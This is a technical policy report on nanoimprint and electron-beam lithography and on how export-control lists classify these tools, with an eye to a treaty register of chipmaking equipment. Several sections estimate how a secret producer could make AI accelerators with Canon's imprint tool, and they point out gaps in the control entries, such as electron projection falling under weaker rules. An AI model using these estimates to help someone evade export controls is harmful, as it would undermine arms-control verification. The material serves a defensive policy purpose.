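No measured speed in the table reaches one pass an hour. Projected speeds can also stay in the literature after work on a machine has ended. *Evolution in Lithography Techniques* (Sharma et al., 2022), published more than three years after Mapper's bankruptcy, describes the company's platform as having 650,000 beamlets and a target of 40 wafers an hour. The machine at CEA-Leti used a tenth as many beamlets. Inspectors who classified tools from review articles could overestimate that machine's speed by a factor of 80.

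Other designs expose a large area at once instead of using separate beams. In electron projection, a mask shapes a broad stream of electrons, much as an optical mask shapes light. Sreenivasan notes that the chip industry had stopped pursuing it by 2017. In a related design, the emitter carried the pattern. Its developers suggested that it could exceed 100 wafers an hour with a strong enough electron source, but their prototype had exposed an area only 3 mm square.

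*High-Throughput Diffuse Electron Projection Lithography*, a 2026 preprint by Wu, Li and colleagues at Peking University, describes a version that needs no electron lenses. A hot filament emits electrons, which pass through thin windows into ordinary air. Collisions with air molecules spread the electrons evenly, and the wafer moves underneath at constant speed. The mask is a single layer of gold nanoparticles that lies directly on the resist and partly blocks the electrons.

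In a vacuum test, the filament emitted more than 600 milliamperes, about 3,500 times the current Mapper planned for its 650,000-beam machine. If all of that current reached the wafer, it would deliver 30 µC/cm² to the whole surface in about 35 milliseconds. The windows and the air would absorb or scatter some of the electrons, so this calculation gives an upper bound on exposure speed, not a demonstrated throughput.

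Exposure would in any case no longer be the slow step. Each wafer needs a fresh gold mask, which the researchers transfer with a soft silicone stamp in up to a minute at 100°C. The stamps they show carry repeating circles 240 nm and 3 micrometres across, far larger and simpler than the features of an accelerator. In their simulations, a gold film 20 nm thick also let through 54% of electrons at 5 kilovolts, although with less energy.

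Alignment is a more serious problem. The operator moves the wafer stage with one motor and two hand-turned screws, which is adequate for a single-layer demonstration but not for aligning layers to within a few nanometres. Sreenivasan argues that polymer moulds are unstable and distort too much for overlay below 5 nm, and the same objection would apply to a silicone stamp.

The stamp is a copy of a hard master, which the researchers make with ultraviolet light or an electron beam. A writer's slowness matters much less for making a master because it has to write the pattern only once. At 10 nA and the 330 µC/cm² needed for 14 nm features, a single-beam machine could expose half the area of a 26 by 33 mm field in under two days, compared with 134 days for a wafer.

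## Canon's nanoimprint tool

Nanoimprint can copy a master template's pattern onto a wafer in little more than a second per field. Canon's FPA-1200NZ2C, the most advanced tool of this kind, patterns up to 100 wafers an hour with four stations running in parallel. In Canon's tests, its average alignment between layers was accurate enough for a chip of the H100's generation.

The main weakness of Canon's tool is defects. At Canon's worst published defect density, fewer than 1% of H100-sized dies would survive 20 imprinted layers. Accelerators assembled from small dies would have far higher yields. One station could pattern the critical layers for 10,000 of these accelerators in about eight days, if the finer pattern did not raise the defect density. Canon and outside analysts also disagree about how long a template lasts, but template life matters less to a secret producer than to a commercial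 factory.

### How the tool prints a field

Sreenivasan describes the template as a quartz plate 152 mm square, cut from the same blanks as optical masks. The pattern covers up to 26 by 33 mm in the middle. The template maker hollows out the plate behind the pattern until the quartz is about 1 mm thick, so that it can bend.

Before patterning, the factory coats the wafer with an adhesion layer 1 to 2 nm thick. The template has a release coating, so resist sticks about 25 times more strongly to the wafer than to the template. The tool then repeats the same cycle for each field:

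1. Inkjet nozzles place 10,000 to 100,000 drops of resist on the field, each about a trillionth of a litre. Software puts more resist where the template has more recesses to fill.
2. The wafer moves under the template. Pressure behind the thin quartz bows it outwards by 10 to 15 micrometres, so the centre touches the drops first.
3. The template flattens, the drops merge, and capillary forces pull the liquid into the recesses. Small bubbles dissolve into the resist.
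4. Microscopes look through the quartz at fine gratings on the template and the wafer. The overlapping gratings form a moiré pattern, a set of broad bands that shift when the gratings are slightly out of line. The tool uses the bands to correct the alignment while the resist is still liquid.
5. Ultraviolet light shines through the template and hardens the resist in about a tenth of a second.
6. The tool lifts the template in another tenth of a second, without shearing off features that may be 2.5 times as tall as they are wide.

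A film of resist, typically 13 to 25 nm thick for features 20 nm wide, remains under the pattern. The factory etches through it before transferring the pattern to the layer below.

The moiré system measures the error at the four corners of the field more than 500 times a second, to better than 1 nm. The wafer stage corrects shifts and rotation, and sixteen actuators squeeze the template's edges to adjust its size and shape. Measurements at four corners cannot detect more complicated distortions, so Canon maps those on earlier wafers and cancels them by heating selected spots with a laser. This works only for distortions that repeat from wafer to wafer.

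### From one field to 100 wafers an hour

In the SemiAnalysis report *Nanoimprint Lithography*, Koch and Patel (2025) estimate that the whole cycle takes about 1.3 seconds for each field. A 300 mm wafer has about 100 fields, including the incomplete ones at the edge, so imprinting takes 130 seconds. Wafer loading, measurement and other tasks add about 10%, for a total of 143 seconds, or 25 wafers an hour for one station and 100 for four.

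The pilot tool that preceded this model ran at 15 wafers an hour, according to *Canon nanoimprint lithography roadmap 2015–2026*, a summary by the patent-data company PatSnap. In *High volume semiconductor manufacturing using nanoimprint lithography*, Hamaya, Seki and colleagues (2018) attribute a later gain in throughput to dispensing resist on several fields at a time.

| Year | One station (layer passes per hour) | Four stations | Source |
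|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15 | none | PatSnap |
| 2017 | 20 | 80 | Sreenivasan |
| 2018 | 22.5 | 90 | Hamaya and colleagues |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 | Koch and Patel |

The 2018 figure for one station is a quarter of the four-station result. The 2025 figures are estimates of maximum throughput, and Koch and Patel say the practical throughput is unknown. Canon's *FPA-1200NZ2C* product page gives the overlay and field size but no speed. It also lists dimensions for a two-station version, so a register would need to record the number of stations as well as the number of machines.

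Even one station completes passes more than 20 times as fast as the 1.1 an hour needed to make 10,000 accelerators a year at a 50% yield. Four stations running for 6,100 hours would complete 610,000 passes, enough for the critical layers of 30,500 wafers at 20 passes per wafer.

A maker of AI accelerators might process more wafers an hour by leaving the edge of each wafer blank. About a third of the fields are incomplete because they cross the edge, and they could not produce an H100-sized die, which takes up almost a whole field. Skipping them would raise one station's speed from 25 to about 37 wafers an hour, although a blank edge could make later etching and polishing less even.

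The owner could also slow the tool down to reduce defects. Filling and alignment take about 1.1 seconds at full speed, according to Sreenivasan. Surface tension holds the liquid at the edge of the patterned area for only a few seconds before it spills into the next field. This limits even a producer that needs only 1.1 passes an hour, whose schedule would allow 33 seconds a field. At 4 seconds a field, one station would still complete about eight passes an hour.

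### Whether the alignment is good enough

Canon specifies an overlay of 4 nm or better, just short of the 3.5 nm that the H100's generation needs.

Canon's tests have shown better overlay than the specification requires. Hamaya and colleagues reported 3.4 nm in mix-and-match use in 2018. *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick, 2026), a presentation from Canon's American nanoimprint subsidiary, gives averages of 2.42 nm in one direction and 2.24 nm in the other for layers imprinted over a pattern from an immersion scanner. The data are labelled "21/12/10", so Canon probably made the measurements in December 2021.

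Those averages meet the quarter rule for the H100's generation and fall within the stricter range of 2.1 to 2.8 nm. They are close to the 2.5 nm overlay that ASML gives between one of its immersion scanners and its EUV machines, but ASML's figure is for product wafers, which are usually harder to align than test wafers.

Some errors were also much larger than the summary figures suggest. On Canon's best wafer, the mean plus three standard deviations was 2.20 nm in one direction, but the largest error was 6.29 nm. That is almost nine standard deviations from the mean, which would practically never happen if the errors were normally distributed. The worst points may be near the wafer's edge, where Sreenivasan says Canon made most of its overlay gains between 2013 and 2015. If so, the producer would lose only some of the outer dies.

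Koch and Patel are much more critical, saying that overlay is about four times too large. They don't state the target, but a quarter of Canon's 4 nm specification is 1 nm, close to the 0.9 nm overlay between ASML's newest standard EUV machines. A secret producer copying an H100-class design does not need overlay that small, though a company competing with TSMC may.

Koch and Patel's criticism of the tool's design is harder to dismiss. The tool reads alignment marks only at the corners of each field, whereas ASML's scanners read ten times as many marks across the wafer. ASML's scanners have time to do this because they have a second stage, which measures one wafer while the first exposes another. Koch and Patel think Canon could fix the problem, but perhaps only with major changes to the machine.

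Micron, an American memory maker and potential customer, has been more positive. Its Tomohiro Iwaki told a 2024 conference that nanoimprint already met the general overlay requirements at the tightest pitch, according to SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*. He was discussing DRAM with a pitch of about 40 nm, for which the stricter rule allows 3 to 4 nm. The H100's wiring has a pitch of 28 nm, so his remark doesn't show whether the tool could make accelerators.

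### What the defect density means for an accelerator

Resnick reports 32 measurements of random defects over five months, with a maximum of 0.030 per square centimetre. In 2017 Sreenivasan reported about 1.1 per square centimetre and estimated that logic chips would need at least a hundredfold reduction. The density has since fallen at least 35-fold.

The next table puts the 0.030 into the Poisson yield model. It counts only random defects from imprinting.

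| Design | 5 imprinted layers | 12 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 814 mm² die | 30% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Four 204 mm² dies | 74% | 48% | 30% |
| Sixteen 51 mm² dies | 93% | 83% | 74% |

The percentages are again for individual dies. To reach a 50% yield on the largest die with 20 layers, Canon would have to cut the density by another factor of seven, to 0.0043.

The defect density of 0.030 was the worst result in five months, so it would be lower on an ordinary day. At half that density, about 9% of the large dies would survive 20 layers. But the yield could be lower than the test suggests, for two reasons. Canon used a pattern of lines and spaces with a half-pitch of 20 to 29 nm, which is coarser than the H100's 14 nm wiring, and smaller faults become harmful as the pattern shrinks. Resnick also doesn't say how fast the tool was running. Gaps in the resist and collapsed features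 were the two main causes of defects, and faster imprinting leaves more gaps.

A yield of 0.8% would not be commercially viable, but the tool is fast enough to make up for much of the loss. Four stations could process 30,500 wafers a year and still produce about 14,000 working H100-sized dies. The factory would be hard to hide, since 30,500 wafers are about three weeks of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity.

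Small dies avoid most of this waste. A wafer would provide about 960 working dies of 51 mm², enough for 60 accelerators of 16 dies each. If 98% of the joins between dies succeed, about 43 of those accelerators would work after assembly, compared with the 30 per wafer assumed for large dies at a 50% yield.

### The dispute over template life

Besides random defects, a damaged template adds repeating faults, which limit its life. Resnick reports a template life of 80 lots, or about 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 wafers per lot. Hamaya and colleagues had reported up to 125 lots, or about 3,100 wafers, with a test template for contact holes. Koch and Patel say that customers trying the tool get about 50 wafers.

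Part of this 40-fold gap may arise because the two sides define a worn-out template differently. Canon appears to end its count of 80 lots when a template has gained 0.1 repeating faults per square centimetre, which is 0.86 faults over a full field, or one for every 2,300 wafers. This is close to a separate target in Resnick's slides of one added particle for every 2,500 wafers, which several of Canon's stations now meet.

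A memory maker can keep using a template with one fault, but a single fatal fault makes a template unusable for H100-sized dies. Making 10,000 accelerators at a 50% yield would take 333 wafers. At Canon's rate, about three of the 20 templates would pick up a fault during that run.

The two sides also disagree about what causes the damage. Sreenivasan attributes repeating faults almost entirely to hard particles caught between the template and the wafer. Koch and Patel think the template's features tend to break off under repeated stamping, which both damages the pattern and creates a loose particle. Cleaner wafers would solve the problem of trapped particles but not breakage, for which Koch and Patel see no clear solution.

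The condition of wafers in a working factory may be part of the explanation. Toshihiro Ifuku of Canon told the 2024 conference that most of the defects in one evaluation were already on the wafers when they entered the tool. If customers' wafers carry more particles than Canon's test wafers, their templates would wear out sooner. No published figures compare the same template on both kinds of wafer, so a template's life on an accelerator pattern could be between 50 wafers and a few thousand.

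Because templates wear out quickly, a factory would have to inspect many of them. An optical mask lasts for well over 100,000 wafers, so thorough inspection is practical. A template that lasts 50 wafers wears out after two hours at full speed, and Koch and Patel say an inspection takes about that long. Each station would therefore need its own inspection machine. They estimate that equipping one modern factory this way would take roughly a year's worldwide output of such machines.

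Templates are also hard to inspect because their features are the same size as the circuit's, while those on an optical mask are four times larger. Resnick says electron-beam inspection has acceptable resolution but is too slow, while optical inspection is fast enough but lacks the resolution. Technicians have repaired templates with 32 nm patterns, but repairs on finer patterns are largely untested.

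A secret producer would need far fewer templates than a commercial factory. The next table shows what making 10,000 accelerators a year would take at 0.030 random defects per square centimetre. It assumes one station running at 25 passes an hour and a separate set of templates for each layer.

| Design | Wafers per year | Hours on one station | Templates, if each lasts 50 wafers | Templates, if each lasts 2,000 |
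|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large die, 20 layers | 22,000 | 17,600 | 8,800 | 220 |
| One large die, 12 layers | 3,100 | 1,500 | 750 | 24 |
| One large die, 5 layers | 565 | 113 | 60 | 5 |
| Sixteen small dies, 20 layers | 231 | 185 | 100 | 20 |

The first row would take three stations and about three inspection machines working all year, at two hours per template. Inspecting the 100 templates in the last row would take one machine about 200 hours. The five-layer case looks easy only because another tool has to print the remaining critical layers.

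The figures exclude faults from every other factory step and dies lost to misalignment, so real requirements would be higher. They still suggest that a template life of 50 wafers would not stop a small producer that used small dies, although Koch and Patel reasonably treat that lifetime as a barrier to commercial use.

### Where templates come from

Factories normally pattern wafers with copies of the original template. A mask writer draws a master, a special imprint machine copies it to make submasters, and the submasters are used to make the working templates. Sreenivasan's 2017 plan was to make more than 100 replicas from each master and pattern more than 1,000 wafers with each replica, or over 100,000 wafers per master. If each replica lasted only 50 wafers, 100 replicas would still cover 5,000, which is ample for a producer that needs a few hundred.

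Resnick gives a target of four templates an hour for the FPA-1100NR2, Canon's machine for replicating master templates. When Canon compared three replicas of one master, the positions of their features differed by no more than 0.4 nm, at three standard deviations. Each replica's own placement error was about 1 nm.

The master is harder to obtain. Koch and Patel say that a template for an advanced chip's critical layers needs features of about 20 nm, compared with about 40 nm for the smallest features on today's most advanced optical masks. Making one therefore requires the best multi-beam mask writers. Any error in a feature's position on the master directly affects the overlay. Resnick gives examples of errors from 0.9 to 1.5 nm.

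An ordinary single-beam writer could expose a master in a few days, but probably not accurately enough, because the stitching errors Greibe measured would exceed the whole overlay allowance for the H100's generation. An evader with a nanoimprint tool would still need an advanced mask writer or a supplier that owned one.

Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), a Japanese company that also makes optical masks, is the main supplier of templates. Sreenivasan wrote in 2017 that DNP had been the exclusive template partner for ten years. According to Resnick, Canon's current replication machines are at a DNP factory and in Utsunomiya, where Canon builds lithography equipment. DNP planned to start up its second and third multi-beam mask writers in the 2024 financial year to develop masks for EUV. Templates may therefore have to compete with EUV masks for time on the same few mask writers.

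DNP (2025) announced a template with lines 10 nm wide in December 2025. It has begun evaluation work and aims to start mass production in 2027. The company suggests that the template could replace some EUV steps for chipmakers that have no EUV equipment, as would be the case for a producer trying to get around ASML's monopoly. DNP seems to expect a fairly small market, since its target for nanoimprint sales in the 2030 financial year is 4 billion yen (about $26 million at 155 yen to the dollar).

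DNP made the 10 nm lines by writing a coarser pattern with an electron beam, then doubling the number of lines by depositing a film and etching. This fits with Koch and Patel's report that customers think features below 20 nm need such doubling because directly written templates are too rough. Doubling works well for regular lines but restricts more complicated patterns, so a 10 nm template does not mean that the tool can print every 10 nm circuit in one imprint.

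Few companies supply templates, so treaty inspectors could monitor those suppliers as well as the tools. Each chip design needs a separate master for every imprinted layer, and it would be hard to order an undeclared set of 12 or 20 from DNP without the company knowing. This check would weaken if a country with its own advanced mask writers learned to make templates.

### Why memory may come first

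Memory chips tolerate 1 to 10 defects per square centimetre, partly because they have spare circuits. Canon's maximum of 0.030 is less than one-thirtieth of the low end of that range. With five imprinted layers, 86% of 1 cm² memory dies would have no imprint defects, and spare circuits could make many of the others usable.

Canon's partners chose flash memory as the first market. Sreenivasan gives an overlay requirement of 5 nm for flash and 3.5 nm for DRAM. Canon's overlay specification meets the flash requirement, and its test results meet both. Resnick says the day-to-day stability of defects is already good enough for mass production of 3D NAND, the layered form of flash.

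The high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators is made from stacked DRAM dies, so it needs the tighter alignment. Iwaki proposed using nanoimprint for the less demanding DRAM layers that would otherwise need EUV. He said it could print a 40 nm pitch, which falls between the limits of deep-ultraviolet and EUV machines.

He also reported that rough edges on the printed pattern left gaps that later filled with metal, and that some features appeared to have burst. These faults occurred in only a few places. He suspected misalignment with earlier layers and thought layout changes would reduce or remove the faults. He still wanted to verify the defect levels and worried about the cost of templates that wear out quickly.

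Canon has tried the process on other layers too. Ifuku showed that it was suitable for the last metal layer of a memory chip. In *Nanoimprint lithography performance* (2024), Yamakawa, Ifuku and colleagues apply it to wiring and cut layers, both of which advanced logic chips also need.

If high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's accelerator production, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, more DRAM could raise output even without more logic dies. Nanoimprint would not remove every limit, because a memory maker also has to stack and connect the dies. But a register designed only around logic chips might not cover memory, the use for which the tool is closest to ready.

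### Who has the tool

Canon (2017) announced in July 2017 that it had supplied an FPA-1200NZ2C to the Yokkaichi plant of Toshiba Memory, now called Kioxia. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix had also joined the development work. Canon put the model on general sale in October 2023.

Canon shipped a nanoimprint tool to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium supported by the University of Texas at Austin, for research and prototypes (Canon, 2024). *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool* (van Gerven, 2024) calls this the first official sale. The institute's backers include Intel, Samsung and the American military research agency DARPA, according to *Canon delivers first nanoimprint lithography tool to US institute* (Tom's Hardware).

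The same article probably overstates the problem when it calls nanoimprint incompatible with production that uses deep-ultraviolet or EUV machines. In its overlay tests, Canon placed imprinted layers over optical ones, and Koch and Patel say the later steps in a factory work the same way whichever tool printed the pattern.

Kioxia and Micron were testing nanoimprint in 2025, in their own research factories or by having Canon run wafers. Koch and Patel quote the companies' conference presentations, which repeatedly list defects, template cost and template life as problems. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that Canon was shipping its first 300 mm tools to early research partners.

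No chipmaker appears to be using the tool for volume production in 2026. In March, Resnick still described defects as the factor that would decide how production lines use nanoimprint. *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン* (2026), an article in the September issue of the Japanese business magazine FACTA, called the technology a test of Canon's future growth. Xin's *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品* (2026) reported that in November Canon still included nanoimprint in its range of chipmaking tools.

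Canon aims to sell 10 to 20 units a year within a few years. Van Gerven (2025), in *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon*, thinks the more likely buyers are makers of less advanced chips, sensors and small optical parts. Their machines would have the same rated speed and overlay as one bought to make accelerator chips, and the main visible difference would be the template.

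## How export-control lists classify these tools today

Export-control lists already cover most nanoimprint and electron-beam tools with published specifications. The lists classify these tools by how finely they print and how accurately they align, not by speed. The same American entry applies to a laboratory electron-beam writer that takes 12 days to complete one layer pass and to a Canon imprint tool that can complete 100 passes an hour. An American rule of December 2024 introduced a limit based on wafers per hour, but only for products that speed up optical scanners.

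### The Wassenaar list and the American entry

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on a common list of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands belong to it, but China does not. Each member writes the list into its own law and decides on export licences itself.

In the American version, entry 3B001 covers equipment for making semiconductors. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) and a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2018), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, both list 3B001 among the entries revised after Wassenaar meetings.

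Part f of the entry covers lithography. Clauses f.2 to f.4 apply the shared Wassenaar controls to non-optical tools, and the United States has added its own overlay clauses. The table gives the wording in force in January 2025, taken from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

| Clause | Kind of tool | What brings a tool under the clause |
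|---|---|---|
| 3B001.f.2 | Imprint | Can produce features of 45 nm or less |
| 3B001.f.3 | Mask writer with a steered electron, ion or laser beam | Spot smaller than 65 nm and image placement under 17 nm, or second-layer overlay under 23 nm |
| 3B001.f.4 | Direct write with a steered, focused electron beam | Beam of 15 nm or less, or overlay under 27 nm |
| 3B001.f.5 | Imprint | Overlay better than 1.5 nm |
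| 3B993.f.2 | Imprint | Overlay above 1.5 nm and up to 4.0 nm |

The mask-writer clause defines spot size as the beam's width at half its peak intensity, because a beam has no sharp edge. Image placement is the distance between where a feature lands on the mask and where the design puts it. Second-layer overlay applies to masks that need two aligned patterns. The placement and overlay figures in f.3 and f.4 are the mean plus three standard deviations.

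Mask writers draw the masters for nanoimprint templates. A separate clause, 3B001.i, covers the templates themselves, but only those for circuits listed in entry 3A001. AI accelerators have their own entry, 3A090, so a template for an accelerator may fall outside this clause unless the chip also meets 3A001.

### Why the drafters could use these measures

An exporter has to classify a machine before shipping it, often without knowing what the customer will print. Toolmakers usually publish resolution and overlay, which a licensing officer can compare with the control list, but throughput depends partly on the customer's resist, dose and pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security makes a similar argument about chips in its January 2025 rule, where it prefers "verifiable technical metrics", such as the manufacturing generation and the number of transistors, because customers may misstate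 a chip's performance.

The officer doesn't need to measure an optical scanner's resolution, because the list defines it by the Rayleigh formula with a fixed process factor. An older version of the list, reproduced in *Annex A*, a guide to the controls from the technology distributor Westcon-Comstor, sets that factor at 0.35. An immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35 then has a calculated resolution of 50 nm, which is outside the 45 nm limit. The later text uses 0.25, which gives 36 nm and changes the scanner's classification by bringing it within the limit.

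No such formula exists for imprint, where the template determines the feature size. The clause requires only that the equipment be "capable" of 45 nm features and doesn't specify how to test this. The lack of a test hardly matters for Canon's tool, which can print features much smaller than 45 nm, but it could cause disputes over cheaper machines that their makers sell for coarse patterns.

Limits based on feature size can also miss what regulators care about. Until December 2024, American rules defined advanced DRAM by a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. The bureau found that manufacturers could fit in much more memory while keeping the half-pitch above 18 nm, by using more compact cells or stacking them. It switched to limits on cell area and memory density. About a month later, it revised both figures to cover more chips, raising the cell-area limit from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres,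 because the first set came from a theoretical model and missed some of the chips it wanted to control. A treaty body would probably also have to correct its first threshold for tools.

### What the December 2024 rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced both overlay clauses for imprint tools. The bureau says the tools in both bands can produce advanced chips and need accurate overlay to do so.

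A tool with overlay better than 1.5 nm needs a licence for export to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau placed tools with overlay of 1.5 to 4.0 nm in 3B993, a new entry for equipment that also has legitimate uses in making older kinds of chip. It decided that such equipment did not warrant a licence requirement for whole countries, so whether a tool under 3B993 needs a licence depends more on the buyer and the intended use.

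The lighter treatment may make little difference, because the new bands mostly cover tools that already fall under the 45 nm clause, 3B001.f.2, which the rule left in place. An imprint tool that aligns to within 4 nm would almost certainly print 45 nm features, so it would also meet that clause and already need a licence for export to China.

The drafting of the imprint clauses is also imprecise. Clause f.5 gives its limit as "1.5" with no unit, although the bureau's explanation makes clear that it means nanometres. A tool with an overlay of exactly 1.5 nm falls into neither band. More seriously, the imprint clauses use only the term "overlay accuracy" and don't specify how to state it. The optical clauses use the error between two layers printed by the same machine, and the direct-write clause uses the mean plus three standard deviations.

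On Canon's best published wafer, the mean plus three standard deviations of overlay error in one direction is inside the 3B993 band, but the largest single error is outside it, so the tool's classification could depend on which figure the exporter reports. An exporter could also choose between overlay on layers printed by the same tool and overlay on layers printed by an optical scanner. A treaty would need the scanner figure to cover mix-and-match production.

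Clause 3B993.f.3 contains the rule's limit on wafers per hour. It covers products "designed or modified to increase the number of wafers processed per hour" by more than 1%, averaged over any period. Matching clauses cover software and technology. All three apply only to the optical scanners in 3B001.f.1 and 3B993.f.1.

The bureau does not need to choose a standard dose or pattern, because the percentage compares the same machine before and after the change. The words "averaged over any time interval" appear to cover a product that reduces stoppages as well as one that raises peak speed. ASML increased the NXE:3800E's output from 220 to 230 passes an hour, a gain of 4.5%, which is well over the limit.

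One per cent of a scanner's rated 330 passes an hour is 3.3 passes, three times the 1.1 passes an hour at which a non-optical tool could print the critical layers of 10,000 accelerators a year. The clause therefore restricts a small improvement to a scanner, but the lists contain no throughput test that would restrict an upgrade taking an electron-beam writer from 0.5 to 1.1 passes an hour. Some upgrades for non-optical tools still need a licence, because 3B001 also covers components "specially designed" for listed equipment. An extra writing chamber for Multibeam's machine would probably be covered, but a faster general-purpose computer might not be.

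Limits on speed appear elsewhere in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text too:

- Clause 3B001.c.4 covers certain etching machines that remove more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute. The bureau says a high etch rate helps provide the throughput that volume manufacturing needs.
- Clause 3B991.b.1.c covers some annealing equipment that processes more than 0.005 square metres of wafer a minute, equivalent to about four 300 mm wafers an hour.
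- Entry 3B994 covers only equipment designed for "volume production", which an exporter can recognise by features such as a port for standard wafer carriers.

Drafters can write speed into a control list. Area per minute is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on wafer size. A carrier port is easier to check than a speed, but it would be a poor test for a treaty because a producer that needs only one pass every 55 minutes could load each wafer by hand.

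### Japan and Canon's tool

Canon builds its imprint tools in Japan, so Japanese law matters most for its exports. As a Wassenaar member, Japan should apply the 45 nm limit to these tools. Japan added immersion scanners and other advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023, for exports to all regions, according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule. The footnote doesn't mention imprint, and it is unclear whether Japan also has an overlay limit for imprint tools.

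The United States claims authority over some foreign-made chipmaking equipment, including machines that contain chips made with American technology. US regulators presume that any integrated circuit was made with such technology, so their rules could cover almost any modern tool. But they generally exempt sales from a list of allied countries, including Japan, whose governments can control the equipment themselves. Whether Canon can sell a tool to a Chinese chipmaker therefore depends mainly on the Japanese government.

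### Running the tools through the entries

The next table applies the American clauses to the published figures for each tool, wherever its maker is based.

| Tool | Finest feature or beam | Overlay | Result | Layer passes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEOL JBX-6300FS | 8 nm line | ±9 to ±20 nm | 3B001.f.4, by overlay and probably beam size | about 0.003 in the base case |
| Xizhi | 8 nm line | not clear | 3B001.f.4, probably by beam size | not published |
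| Mapper FLX-1200 | 25 nm beam | 15 to 25 nm | 3B001.f.4, by overlay only | 0.5 |
| SecureFoundry's writer | not published | not published | cannot be determined | 0.44 |
| Multibeam MBX | 30 nm line | 9 to 15 nm | 3B001.f.4, by overlay | 1 to 2 per chamber |
| Canon FPA-1200NZ2C | well under 45 nm | 4 nm | 3B001.f.2 by feature size, 3B993.f.2 by overlay | up to 100 |

The direct-write limits are very loose for a modern accelerator. An overlay of 27 nm is nearly eight times the error that the H100's generation can tolerate. As a result, the clause covers university electron-beam writers that could never supply a factory. If a treaty used the same limits as its registration threshold, the machines at Waterloo, Leeds and Shanghai Jiao Tong would all have to be registered.

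Two of the multi-beam machines are closer to falling outside the clause than the table suggests. Mapper's beam was too wide to meet the 15 nm limit, and the 25 nm overlay in its standard exposure was only 2 nm inside the overlay limit. The MBX's own overlay limit grows with line width, from 9 nm on a 30 nm line to 30 nm on a 100 nm line, and the 30 nm figure would be outside the clause. The clause doesn't specify a line width for the test.

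Canon's overlay specification of 4 nm is at the top of the 3B993 band. The machine would fall outside the band if Canon rated it at 4.1 nm, although the 45 nm clause would still cover it. By the quarter rule, an overlay of up to 5 nm is good enough for 7-nanometre wiring, so the band's upper limit is slightly too low to cover every imprint tool that could make such chips.

The 45 nm clause would seem to also cover Canon's FPA-1100NR2, which copies templates, because the clause isn't limited to tools that print on wafers. The mask-writer clause would not cover it, because the machine has no steered beam.

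Electron projection is the clearest gap. The direct-write clause requires a steered, focused beam, but the Peking University system exposes a wide area to electrons through a mask. It would fall under 3B991.b.2.g, which covers electron projection equipment that can print patterns finer than 2.5 micrometres. The licence requirements for 3B991 are much weaker. The prototype is too crude to matter, but an accurate version could be faster than any of the steered-beam writers and still fall under 3B991.

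### Controls based on what a tool can do

In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute proposed that Congress order "capability-based" controls on lithography. It argues that current rules rely too much on the chip generation a tool was designed for, or on what the buyer says it will make. SMIC, for example, has tested a scanner designed for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre ones. The institute would base thresholds on measurable properties such as aperture size, overlay, wavelength and immersion. It also wants a presumption that licences for China will be refused, and an end to servicing for capable machines already there.

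The criticism is partly overstated, since 3B001 and 3B993 already classify tools by wavelength, calculated resolution and overlay. The larger difference is in who needs a licence, because controls under 3B993 depend heavily on the buyer, while the institute would apply similar technical limits to everyone in the country.

The institute doesn't explain why it leaves out throughput. One likely reason is that immersion scanners are all fast, so speed would do little to distinguish them. The four properties it chose are also fixed by the machine's design. And because the institute wants to deny China these scanners altogether, it doesn't need to decide how many wafers would be acceptable.

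Speed is nevertheless central to the case made by the institute, which estimates the danger from the number of passes China's scanners could complete in a year. If those machines printed one wafer a day, they would threaten American leadership no more than a university laboratory does. The principle of regulating a tool by what it can produce extends naturally to its throughput.

The case for adding throughput is stronger for non-optical tools. Aperture, wavelength and immersion describe optical systems, so overlay is the only one of the four properties that would sensibly apply to an imprint tool or an electron-beam writer. Without throughput, a rule based on overlay would treat a very slow but accurate writer the same as a factory machine.

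If only tools that met both an overlay threshold and a speed threshold needed a licence, fewer tools would be controlled, but the institute wants to control more. It also worries about upgrades after sale, and speed is one of the easier properties to upgrade. Its reasoning would probably support a threshold based on the speed a machine could reach with available parts, rather than its speed on delivery.

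### A licence judges a sale

Officials approve or refuse an export licence for a single transaction after considering the machine, the buyer, the destination and the intended use. But a register has to record which machines exist, where they are and what they can do now, including those never sold abroad.

Many of the relevant machines have never needed an export licence. SecureFoundry runs its writers inside the United States, Zhejiang University developed Xizhi in China for Chinese users, and Canon supplied an imprint tool to a memory plant in Japan. An export-control agency therefore has no routine reason to know how many such machines exist.

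New controls also do little about machines already exported. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the Netherlands extended its controls on immersion scanners only in September 2024, which gave Chinese companies about two years to stockpile them. The December 2024 US rule let some shipments already in transit continue until 3 February 2025. A treaty register could instead require owners to declare every machine they hold on the day it takes effect.

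After delivery, American rules apply to a transfer within a country only if the machine's user or use changes. A company that moved an electron-beam writer between two of its own laboratories for the same work would not need permission, but a register organised by site would have to record the move. Under the December 2024 rule, exporters must treat two buildings as one facility if a physical connection lets them make chips together, unless the exporters can show otherwise. This covers SMIC's buildings, which are joined by a bridge, but not a producer that moves wafers by road between unconnected buildings.

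One exemption in that rule already resembles a register. It lets approved factories buy older equipment without individual licences. The supplier must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security 45 days before shipment, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the factory isn't using the equipment for advanced chips. The bureau expected 306 installation reports a year. Only one company qualified at first. The exemption also excludes everything in 3B001 and 3B993, so its notices and reports don't cover the imprint tools and steered-beam writers in those entries.

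Service visits could help a treaty body keep its records current if engineers reported each registered tool's location and any upgrades. The American Enterprise Institute says immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff. Such reporting would work less well for a laboratory electron-beam writer whose owner can maintain it without the manufacturer.

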